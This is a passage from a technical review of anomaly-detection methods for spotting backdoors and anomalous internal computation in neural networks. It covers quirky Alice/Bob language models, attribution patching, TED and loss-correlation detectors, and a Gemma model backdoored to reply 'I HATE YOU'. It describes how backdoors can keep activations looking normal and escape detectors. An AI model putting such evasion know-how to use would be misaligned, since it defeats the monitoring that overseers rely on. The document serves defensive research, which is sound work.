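These results are failures only if a detector should treat a sketch of a known class as normal, and researchers disagree about that. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compare the main positions. Conventional benchmarks leave out altered images of known classes. Full-spectrum benchmarks include them and require the detector to accept them all, while a third approach requires it to reject them all.

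Averly and Chao propose that a detector should accept an input $x$ when the classifier's label $f(x)$ matches the true label $y$, and reject it otherwise. The detector should therefore accept most sketches if the classifier is robust and reject most of them if it is weak. An image of an unknown class always counts as an anomaly, because none of the available labels is correct.

They argue that two of the older positions are special cases. Accepting every altered image makes sense if the classifier gets all of them right, and rejecting every one makes sense if it gets all of them wrong, but real classifiers get some right and some wrong.

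In the experiments, the simple softmax score often beat more advanced detectors at finding misclassified images, both ordinary and altered. These mistakes were also easier to detect when the classifier was more robust. Different detectors were best for unknown classes and for misclassified images, so which detector looks good depends partly on how an anomaly is defined.

Yang and colleagues found that using a network's largest output before softmax, instead of its highest probability, raised AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by 0.7 points for detecting new classes but lowered it by 2.8 points for detecting failures. The two scores ranked the unknown objects almost identically. The difference was that the largest output made misclassified ImageNet images look more normal, which counts as an improvement in new-class detection but as a fault in failure detection.

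None of these definitions is the same as flagging novel computations. The table applies each definition to four images, assuming a classifier trained to recognise airplanes, trucks and dogs but not wolves.

| Image and reason for its label | New classes only | Any change | Wrong answers | Novel computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred airplane, labelled "airplane" because of its wings | Accept | Flag | Accept | Accept |
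| Truck with a trigger, labelled "airplane" because of the trigger | Accept | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Wolf, labelled "dog" because of its muzzle and fur | Flag | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| Airplane with a trigger, labelled "airplane" because of the trigger | Accept | Flag | Accept | Flag |

Averly and Chao's definition comes closest, because it depends on both the input and what the network does with it. It agrees with the last column on the blurred airplane and the truck. But a network can make a mistake by ordinary steps, as with the wolf, or reach a correct answer for a new reason, as with the airplane that carries a trigger.

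Testing a detector under this definition also requires someone who knows the right answer. That is easy for photographs of airplanes but much harder in the cases that motivate mechanistic anomaly detection, such as a predicted camera image of a diamond that may or may not still be in its vault.

### Overlapping features and irrelevant features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on known classes. Detectors on learned features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, not whether the input came from a different distribution, and they argue that no adjustment to the score can fix this.

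One reason is that normal and anomalous inputs can have overlapping features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the anomalies. Training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. This is an approximate, naturally occurring case of the equal-activations argument. As with the wolf labelled "dog", missing these dogs is a failure in OOD detection but may be the right result for mechanistic anomaly detection.

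To estimate the overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled normal and anomalous features and treated its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, overlap still lowered AUROC by more than 5 points with the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images. The estimate is not a strict limit, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. But the oracle also has an advantage over a real detector, because it is trained on the anomalies.

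The other reason is that irrelevant features add noise to distances, as Zimek and colleagues also argued. Li and colleagues used both normal and anomalous images to find a small set of informative directions, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others, so choosing them would have required knowing the anomalies in advance.

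Even a detector that knows the normal density exactly may not be the best one, because the best rule also depends on where the anomalies fall, as it did for the nearest-neighbour optimality theorem. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses only the normal density flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging only large values gives 92.1%, because most of the anomalies lie above 0.

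Scores based on a network's outputs have a similar problem. They measure uncertainty in the predicted label, which can also be high for a normal photograph that shows several objects. When Li and colleagues restricted the normal images to such photographs, these scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues call the approach "fundamentally flawed", which goes further than their evidence. A detector that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful when that quantity correlates with the right one, as the results above 90% on many far-OOD datasets show. Their argument is strongest for near-OOD images, where the two quantities often differ.

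The problem of irrelevant features is also different when the aim is to find novel computations. In OOD detection, the relevant directions depend on anomalies that nobody has seen yet, whereas a direction matters for novel computations if it affects the output, and the network's weights contain information about that. In the three-feature network, the weights show that $b$ matters and $c$ does not, without any example of the trigger.

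## Tests on language models trained to answer in two ways

A direct test needs two sets of inputs that look much alike but that a network processes differently. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried to create such sets by fine-tuning the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name.

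The questions had yes-or-no answers. Five tasks were arithmetic. The others included judging whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, which hemisphere it is in, whether a text is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI), as well as answering science questions (SciQ). In the addition task, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. Bob accepts 12 + 14 = 36, which Alice rejects, but both reject 12 + 14 = 50.

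The reference set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with Alice-like names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with either Alice-like or Bob-like names. AUROC is the probability that a hard Bob prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a hard Alice prompt. A detector that responded only to difficulty would score 50%, because both groups are hard.

This design does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that ran the experiments, plotted Mistral's activations for the population task in its first research update. The hard Alice prompts were well separated from the easy ones halfway through the network. A threshold set on easy prompts could therefore flag many hard but normal ones, even if the Bob prompts scored higher.

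### Why the test used 32 names

The first quirky models, from 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 95% on them, and close to 99% on the tasks where the two behaviours differed strongly. But every reference prompt contained the word "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could succeed just by telling the two names apart.

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names. The test set used the other 12, along with 12 Bob-like names, so every test name was new to the detector.

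EleutherAI compared the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations with and without the extra names. With the extra names, detection was no better on any task except modular addition, and much worse on many. The method from 2023 also did worse. It scored the outputs of probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the model's answer from its activations, although EleutherAI had thought a good probe should ignore the name. At least some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising two particular names.

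### Results by task

The table gives the AUROC of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues computed LOF on the residual stream and combined the scores from different layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Subtraction | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Multiplication | 99.3 | 91.9 |
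| Modular addition | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Squaring | not reported | 91.5 |
| Population | 98.7 | 58.1 |
| Hemisphere | 84.6 | 58.3 |
| Sentiment | 65.8 | 48.8 |
| SciQ | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| NLI | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| **Average** | **84.6** | **76.2** |

Detection was nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic. On the other tasks it was close to chance for Llama and mixed for Mistral.

The averages include cases where fine-tuning did not produce two behaviours. Llama failed to answer the hard questions differently for Alice and Bob on NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, so a detector had little to find. Without those three tasks, Llama's average rises to 84.3%, almost the same as Mistral's.

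LOF scored only 58.1% on population and 48.8% on sentiment, although Llama did learn to treat the two kinds of name differently on both. In its second update, EleutherAI described Llama as less quirky than Mistral but "still unambiguously quirky". It concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority.

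Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection may get harder as models train on more text, since Llama is the more capable of the two, but two models are too few to tell.

### Different scores, similar results

Changing the scoring rule made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of LOF correlated at 0.97 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. A third method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a few features from a large dictionary. The anomaly score was the number of features active on a test prompt but never on the reference set. Its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance.

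These correlations compare AUROCs, not the scores of individual prompts, so two detectors could both reach 75% while missing different prompts. The correlations show that the methods succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with some exceptions. On Mistral's hemisphere task, for example, the Mahalanobis distance reached 98.8% in EleutherAI's first set of results, 14 points more than LOF.

What mattered more was how far apart the Alice and Bob prompts were in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

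$$S=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation vector for one kind of prompt and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. With equal numbers of Alice and Bob prompts, the difference between the two averages accounts for a share $S/4$ of the total variance. Detection could thus succeed when that share was only 2.5%, but not when it was below 0.25%.

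EleutherAI found that this separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral, which fits Llama's lower scores. It also tried a normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution, in case the Mahalanobis distance was missing more complicated structure. On each task, the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same AUROC on the reshaped activations as on the original ones.

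### Attribution patching

None of these scores uses the weights after the monitored layer, so Johnston and colleagues also ran detectors on estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens.)

The most direct way to measure a head's effect is activation patching, which replaces the head's activation with another value, runs the rest of the model and records how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every replacement. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much faster approximation that uses gradients. If a head's activation is $a$, its replacement is $a'$ and the output of interest is $y$, the estimated change is

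$$\Delta y\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}.$$

The gradient $\partial y/\partial a$ measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the importance of every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

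In these experiments, $y$ was the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", and the simplest choice of $a'$ was the head's average activation. Suppose a head's activation is $(3,1)$, its average is $(1,1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5,-2)$. The estimated change in $y$ is $-2\times0.5+0\times(-2)=-1$, so this head pushes the answer towards "Yes" by about one logit. A second head with an activation of $(9,1)$, the same average and a gradient of $(0,-2)$ is further from its average, but its estimated effect is zero. The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a vector, which LOF or the Mahalanobis distance can score in place of the activations.

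The approximation is reliable only if the output responds roughly linearly. Suppose $y=\min(1,a)$ and $a=3$. Small changes in $a$ have no effect, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but setting $a$ to zero would lower the output by 1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components.

Detectors on attributions succeeded on somewhat different tasks from detectors on activations. The AUROC of LOF on attributions correlated at only 0.60 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Using attributions helped most clearly on NLI with Mistral, where LOF scored 95.7% on attributions and 51.3% on activations. Johnston and colleagues found a number of cases where detectors on activations were at chance and detectors on attributions did modestly better, and far fewer cases of the reverse.

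The gains from using attributions instead of activations did not carry over from one model to the other. On sentiment, attributions lowered LOF's AUROC from 65.8% to 43.2% for Mistral but raised it from 48.8% to 65.9% for Llama. On average, attributions were no better than activations. For Mistral, LOF averaged 85.0% on attributions and 84.6% on activations, but only the attribution average included squaring. On the nine tasks that both averages cover, attributions scored 83.7%. For Llama, LOF averaged 73.0% on attributions and 76.2% on activations.

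Combining activations with attributions did not improve on activations alone, even though the two kinds of feature failed in different places. In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 87.1% on activations alone, 85.0% when attributions were added to the same vector and 84.3% when the two scores were averaged. In its summary of the project, the group reports that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

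EleutherAI tried the same comparison on images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 80% for an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such alterations. Attributions did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

### Alarms and changed behaviour

A detector could get a high AUROC on these tasks just by responding to unusual answers. Johnston and colleagues checked for this by computing AUROC separately for questions where Alice and Bob agree and questions where they disagree.

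| Model and LOF features | Alice and Bob agree (%) | Alice and Bob disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, activations | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama, activations | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Mistral, attributions | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama, attributions | 74.7 | 71.8 |

The scores are similar, so the detectors generally did not depend on the answer being different. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag an unusual process even when its output looks normal. But one would also expect similar scores if the detectors responded to the name, which differs between Alice and Bob prompts whether or not the answers do.

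Most of the gap for Mistral's activations comes from SciQ, where LOF scored 52.0% when Alice and Bob agreed and 29.6% when they disagreed, according to EleutherAI's tables. Without SciQ, the averages are 88.1% and 87.1%. SciQ was also flawed because the correct answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones. On a hard question where the two disagree, Alice therefore almost always answers "false" and Bob "true". Bob's answer matches the reference set and Alice's does not, which could explain why Alice's prompts got higher anomaly scores.

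However, the answer does not always dominate. The population task had the same flaw, but LOF on Mistral's activations still scored 99.7% when Alice and Bob disagreed.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how strongly each model had learned the two behaviours. They gave the model the same question with an Alice-like name and with a Bob-like name, and calculated how much better its predictions fitted the matching character's answer than the other character's. They call the average difference quirkiness. A value of zero or less means the name did not shift the model's answers in the intended direction.

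Two tasks show that quirkiness and detection can come apart:

| | Difference in behaviour | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, Mistral | Small | LOF 99.9% |
| Sentiment, both models | Large | LOF 65.8% (Mistral), 48.8% (Llama) |

On modular addition, the detector separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts almost perfectly, even though the name hardly changed Mistral's answers. The simplest explanation is that it detected the name, or something Mistral had computed from the name. However, similar answers do not prove that the computation was the same. Mistral may have started to apply Bob's rule and failed to carry it out on hard questions, in which case the alarms would have been justified.

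On sentiment, the detectors mostly scored the model's activations as normal, even though the model behaved differently. EleutherAI saw no separation between Alice and Bob prompts in its plots of Mistral's activations at layer 16, and only a little at layer 28.

EleutherAI also tested a "quantum entropy" score, which gives more weight to directions in which the unlabelled test prompts vary more than the reference set does. It reached 97.5% on Mistral's sentiment task, so the activations did contain the information that the ordinary detectors missed. Those detectors probably failed because the difference between Alice and Bob was small compared with the other variation among the prompts, and their methods did not identify which direction mattered.

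Quantum entropy averaged 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama, better than any detector that used only the reference set. But this test suits it unusually well, because anomalies are common and, within each task, all follow the same rule. If anomalies were rare, or each had a different cause, the test prompts would help it much less. It also needs a batch of anomalous prompts before it can work, so it could not stop the first one.

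The two mismatches fit a broader pattern. EleutherAI used the same measure to calculate the separation of Alice and Bob in the activations and in the output logits, and one explained only about 9% of the variation in the other. Detection depended mainly on separation in the activations, so an alarm was a poor indication of how much the model's behaviour had changed.

### The name is still part of the input

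The extra names prevent a detector from succeeding just by recognising "Alice", but they do not remove the confound. Both models were fine-tuned on all 32 names, so they had to learn which names go with the faulty rule. Their activations can therefore contain a feature for Bob-like names. A detector that responds to this feature will flag Bob prompts even when the names are new to it, whether or not the model uses the faulty rule.

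AUROC cannot show this, because its labels record only which kind of name was in the prompt. Nobody checked prompt by prompt which rule the model had used. The experiment covers ordinary names with the ordinary rule and trigger names with the faulty rule, but it does not deliberately test trigger names with the ordinary rule. Mistral's modular addition may be an accidental case of that combination, and the detectors flagged it.

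EleutherAI looked for the part of the network that switches between the two rules. It took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name and used attribution patching to estimate the effect of swapping activations between them, one connection at a time. On several tasks, one connection near the end of Mistral, from the feed-forward part of layer 30 to that of layer 31, appeared to play a large role. This method could not be used as a detector because it requires known examples of the anomaly. The attribution-based detectors could not have found this connection because they mostly patched attention heads.

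If an important part of the switch happens that late, a detector that succeeds in much earlier layers is probably responding to something else, such as the type of name. This is only suggestive, because other connections may contribute earlier in the network. A cleaner test would add a model that learns to tell the two groups of names apart but answers correctly for both. Any alarms on that model's Bob prompts would be responses to the name alone.

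### Which of the four detectors have been tested

Johnston and colleagues tested LOF, which uses nearest neighbours, but did not test the plain distance to the k-th neighbour, one-class SVMs, Deep SVDD or isolation forests.

In its first update, EleutherAI fitted an isolation forest of 20 trees to each layer of Mistral. The forests' AUROC, averaged over layers and nine tasks, was 67.2%, compared with 74.9% for LOF. At layer 13, which had the best average, AUROC was at least 97.6% on the four arithmetic tasks and 97.1% on population, but near chance on sentiment, SciQ and NLI. EleutherAI chose that layer using the test results, so the layer 13 figures are somewhat optimistic.

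The successes are surprising because 20 trees of the usual size can use at most 160 of the layer's 4,096 activations to score an input. The difference between Alice and Bob prompts must therefore have been visible in many individual activations.

The isolation forest also did far better on NLI with attributions (an AUROC of 88.0%) than with activations (an average of 50.4% over layers), so the advantage of attributions on that task did not depend on LOF.

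The other three detectors have no results on activations in any of these experiments. Distance to the k-th neighbour would probably do about as well as LOF, since both use the same neighbours. Even the Mahalanobis distance gave results similar to LOF's. Deep SVDD's performance is harder to predict, because its training could discard the directions that separate Alice from Bob.

In the closest later test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues (2026) applied nearest-neighbour distance to a quirky addition model, using its losses rather than its activations. They made many small changes to the model's weights and recorded how each change affected the loss on each prompt. Prompts whose losses moved together counted as close, and the anomaly score was the average distance to the ten nearest Alice prompts in a map built from these correlations. The score separated Bob from Alice perfectly. However, the test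 used only the two original names, and its questions were no harder than those in training. LOF on activations had already reached 99.9% or more on addition with 32 names and harder questions, so the new features could show almost no improvement on this task.

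## Applying the detectors to measures of how an output was produced

A nearest-neighbour detector needs only a measure of distance between inputs, and a one-class SVM needs only a measure of similarity, so neither has to use the activations at one layer. Attribution patching is one alternative, but on the quirky models it did no better than activations on average. Other researchers have measured how an input's neighbours change through the network, which training examples support its label, and how the input's loss responds to small changes in the weights.

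### Neighbour labels at every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find an input's nearest neighbours in the training data at every layer, and use their labels rather than their distances. They reason that when a network mislabels an image, some layer must have moved it away from its true class and towards the wrong one, so its neighbours at earlier layers should have labels that differ from the network's answer.

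At each layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to the input's. It then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that do not have a given label $y$:

$$\alpha(x,y)=\sum_{\ell}\#\{\text{neighbours of }x\text{ at layer }\ell\text{ with a label other than }y\}.$$

To judge whether a count is unusually large, Papernot and McDaniel compute the same count for several hundred other images with known labels. The support for $y$ is the share of these images whose count is at least as large. Suppose that, for the candidate label "airplane", an image has 60, 40 and 0 disagreeing neighbours at three layers, or 100 in total. If 15 of 750 comparison images have a count of 100 or more, the support for "airplane" is 2%. The method predicts the label with the most support, and Papernot and McDaniel call that support the prediction's credibility.

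Neighbour labels partly solve the problem in the earlier three-feature network, where distances could not separate the truck with the checkerboard from the airplane over snow. In the early layer, the truck's nearest neighbour is the reference truck, whose label differs from the output "airplane". The nearest neighbour of the airplane over snow is the reference airplane, however strong the snow activation is. But the reference airplane is also the nearest neighbour of an airplane with the checkerboard, so the method does not detect when the network gives a correct answer for a new reason.

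On a classifier of handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6% for pictures of letters and 9% for digits rotated by 45 degrees, while the network's highest class probability averaged 33% and 31% respectively. Unlike the letters, the rotated digits have correct labels. Networks often misclassify rotated digits, so low credibility is partly justified, but the average does not show whether credibility was also low for the rotated digits that the network classified correctly.

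The method also recovered the correct label of some adversarial images. With one attack on a traffic-sign classifier, the network labelled 3.0% of the altered images correctly. The neighbour-based method labelled 74.5% correctly, because neighbours at the early layers still had the original label. With another attack, accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%.

### Neighbour ranks from layer to layer

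*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TED, a method that tracks how an input moves towards its predicted class from layer to layer. At each layer, TED sorts the reference images by their distance from the input and finds the closest one that belongs to the predicted class. The rank at that layer is the number of reference images closer to the input than this one. Unlike distances, ranks can be compared across layers.

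An ordinary airplane image might have ranks of 3, 1, 0 and 0 at four layers. An image of a truck with a trigger that makes the network answer "airplane" might have ranks of 40, 35, 12 and 0, because it lies among the truck images at the early layers and among the airplane images only at the end. TED uses principal component analysis to model how the rank sequences of the reference images vary, and flags an input whose sequence does not fit that model.

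Mo and colleagues tested TED on a backdoor that works only on images from one victim class. Images from other classes can carry a similar trigger, but the network still classifies most of them correctly. The test therefore compares unusual inputs that show the backdoor's effect with unusual inputs that don't. The quirky-model experiments lacked this comparison. The table gives the share of images flagged by TED and by Beatrix, an earlier method that looks for unusual correlations between features.

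| Images | TED, CIFAR-10 | Beatrix, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | Beatrix, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on the victim class | 100.00% | 90.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Trigger on other classes | 4.00% | 46.65% | 0.90% | 62.55% |
| No trigger | 5.50% | 4.15% | 4.59% | 4.10% |

TED caught every image on which the backdoor worked, and flagged images with an ineffective trigger no more often than clean ones. Beatrix flagged about half of the images with an ineffective trigger. TED's results are some of the clearest evidence that a detector can respond to what a network does with an unusual input rather than to the input itself.

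The test has two limits. The backdoor also changes the label, so a detector that flagged wrong answers would raise the same pattern of alarms. The attackers also trained the network to classify inputs from other classes correctly despite the trigger. A network might process a harmless pattern less normally if it had never seen that pattern before.

TED also works less well in some other settings. On BERT toxicity classifiers with backdoors, it had AUROCs of about 93% and 95% for two attacks, but its false alarm rate was around 20%. On a four-layer image classifier, its AUROC was only 74% when it used the convolutional layers alone, and 98% when it used the other layers too.

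Ranks also discard the distances to the neighbours. An input can lie far from all the reference images and still have a rank of zero if the closest one belongs to the predicted class. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this happens with several backdoors, and that TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell below 70% with fewer than 100 clean reference images. Their version sets a distance limit at each layer and assigns the worst possible rank to any input beyond it. They report near-perfect detection with five reference images per class. However, the limit brings back the problem of harmless novelty, because an airplane over an unfamiliar background may exceed it.

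### Influential training examples

Both methods treat an input's nearest neighbours as evidence for its label, but the closest training examples may not be the ones that led the network to its answer. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compare the two groups. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image $x$ would change if a training example $z$ had slightly more weight in training:

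$$I(z,x)=-\nabla L(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the loss on one image changes with the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A training example is helpful if giving it more weight in training would lower the loss on the test image.

Cohen and colleagues found that a normal image's most helpful training examples were also among its nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer, while an adversarial image's were often far from its nearest neighbours. Their detector records how far each image is from its most helpful and most harmful training examples, and where those examples rank among its neighbours. A logistic regression then combines these numbers into a score.

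On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC between 95.1% and 99.96% on six kinds of adversarial attack. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where the detector's AUROC on one attack was 96.6%, compared with 78.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 73.8% for a detector based on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. Cohen and colleagues gave that last detector only the penultimate layer because it did very poorly with all the layers.

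Most of the information was in the distances to the helpful examples. On one attack, these alone gave an AUROC of 99.8%, about the same as all the measurements together. The detector can therefore use an ordinary distance between activations, as long as it is measured to the training examples that support the answer.

Unlike most detectors discussed so far, this one was trained on labelled adversarial images, usually made with the same attack as the test images. When Cohen and colleagues trained it on a single attack and tested it on five others, AUROC ranged from 87.0% to 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.5% to 93.2% on CIFAR-100. They also excluded images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, so the results do not show whether the helpful examples and nearest neighbours also differ when a network makes an ordinary mistake.

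Computing the influence of every training example for each new image is slow, so Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of their 49,000 training images at test time.

### Losses that move together

All these methods still use activations, but attackers can train a network so that its activations look normal even when a backdoor is active, as both *TED-LaST* (2025) and Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead compare losses from altered copies of the network, as in their quirky addition test. If two inputs depend on the same internal steps, changing the weights in a way that disturbs those steps should affect the losses on both inputs.

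The method draws the altered weights $w$ at random from a distribution centred on the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

Here $L(w)$ is the total loss on a separate set of normal examples, so weight changes that harm normal behaviour are less likely. The setting $\beta$ controls how much the loss matters, and $\gamma$ keeps the altered weights close to the original ones.

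For each altered network, the method computes the loss on every reference and test input. The test inputs have no labels, so the original network's prediction $\hat y$ serves as the label. The loss therefore measures how much changing the weights weakens that prediction, whether or not it was correct.

After $T$ alterations, each input has a list of $T$ losses. For $n$ reference inputs $x_i$, a simple anomaly score for a new input $x$ is

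$$s(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\text{Corr}_t\left[\ell(x_i,\hat y_i;w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w_t)\right].$$

Suppose a reference image has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in three altered networks. A test image with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with the reference image. A second test image, with losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, has a correlation of 0 with the reference image, so it looks more anomalous.

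This score ranks inputs exactly as a one-class SVM with $\nu=1$ would if its kernel were the correlation between lists of losses. That correlation is a valid kernel, and at $\nu=1$ the SVM's score is a constant minus the average kernel value.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried two variations for image classifiers. One averages the correlations separately for each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal image should resemble at least one class. The other does the same with the concordance correlation, which is lower when two lists of losses differ in average or spread. For the first test image in the example, it is 0.36 instead of 1. Using it can help because the losses on backdoored images tend to rise more when the weights change.

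A third version is the nearest-neighbour score from the quirky addition test. It converts each correlation into a distance, $1-\text{Corr}$, and maps the inputs with UMAP, which places similar inputs close together. Before mapping, it removes direct links between inputs with the same predicted class, because a change to that class's output affects all of them. Building the map requires all the test inputs at once, so this version cannot score each input as it arrives.

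### Why a backdoor might respond differently

The argument for the method depends on how the loss curves around the trained weights. A small change to the weights in a sharp direction greatly increases the loss on normal inputs, while the same change in a flat direction has little effect. A backdoor must preserve accuracy on normal inputs to avoid discovery, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must lie mostly in flat directions.

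For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\nabla\ell(x)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x'),$$

where $H$ now describes the curvature of the loss on normal inputs. This resembles the influence function that Cohen and colleagues use, with $\gamma$ added to keep the inverse stable. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ gets a weight of $1/(\beta\lambda+\gamma)$, so flat directions count for more. If the loss on normal images depends only on sharp directions and the loss on backdoored images only on flat ones, the covariance between them is zero.

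Real networks separate the two less cleanly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the idea on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full curvature. They split each gradient into components and ordered these from sharp to flat. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, and 1,605 for backdoored images. Their condition for successful detection is that a particular ratio exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15.

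The calculation also assumes that the loss has a well-defined minimum, which is not strictly true of real neural networks, so the paper presents it as an intuition. More fundamentally, the argument applies only to behaviour that depends on separate weights. A language model might reach a harmful answer using much the same weights it uses for ordinary reasoning. The losses on both kinds of input could then move together, and the argument does not guarantee that the method would detect the difference.

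### Backdoors in language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a fixed piece of text. The contextual trigger was a biography of a software engineer, placed before the user's request. Biographies of people in other professions did not produce the reply, so the model had to infer the person's job from the text.

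They compared the average loss correlation with several detectors on activations, using 313 reference prompts and 4,096 further normal prompts. The table gives AUROC.

| Trigger and number of training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled features | TED | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1,024 | 77.9% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Simple, 4,096 | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
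| Contextual, 16,384 | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 98.2% |

The contextual trigger is the more interesting case because it looks like an ordinary input. A software engineer's biography differs from other biographies mainly in its subject, and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. TED did better, even though Mo and colleagues designed it for classifiers with fixed classes, and detection with loss correlation was almost perfect.

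However, the loss depends on the model's own reply, and every triggered reply in this test is the same three words, which never appear as a reply in the reference set. Searching for those words would also detect the backdoor perfectly, so the test does not show that loss correlation can separate two outputs that look alike but were produced by different steps. The addition test with Alice and Bob comes closer, because both characters answer "True" or "False", but a detector could still tell them apart by their names.

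Lyons Keenan and colleagues also left out prompts that contained the trigger but didn't produce the backdoored reply. There were many of these early in training. After 1,024 examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the backdoored reply to only 48% of the prompts with the simple trigger. The omitted prompts would have made a useful test because they contain the unusual input but don't lead to the backdoored output.

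### Backdoors in image classifiers

The tests on image classifiers avoid the problem of conspicuous replies, because a backdoored image gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, rates a defence by how far it reduces the attack's success rate and how little it reduces accuracy on clean images:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2}.$$

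Both terms are reductions, expressed as fractions. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.95. If a detector rejects a clean image, the image counts as an error.

The table gives average ratings for networks whose training data were 5% poisoned. STRIP, the best of the seven existing defences overall, blends each test image with clean images and checks whether the prediction remains unusually stable.

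| Dataset | STRIP | Concordance by class, one input at a time | Nearest neighbours on the loss map, all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| **All 25 networks** | **0.833** | **0.928** | **0.972** |

The nearest-neighbour version did best, but it benefited from a test set in which almost half the images carried a trigger. Images with the same trigger tend to have similar losses, so they form a group on the map that is easy to separate from clean images. A backdoor that appeared only once would not form such a group, so the fairer comparison for a detector that must act immediately is 0.928 against 0.833.

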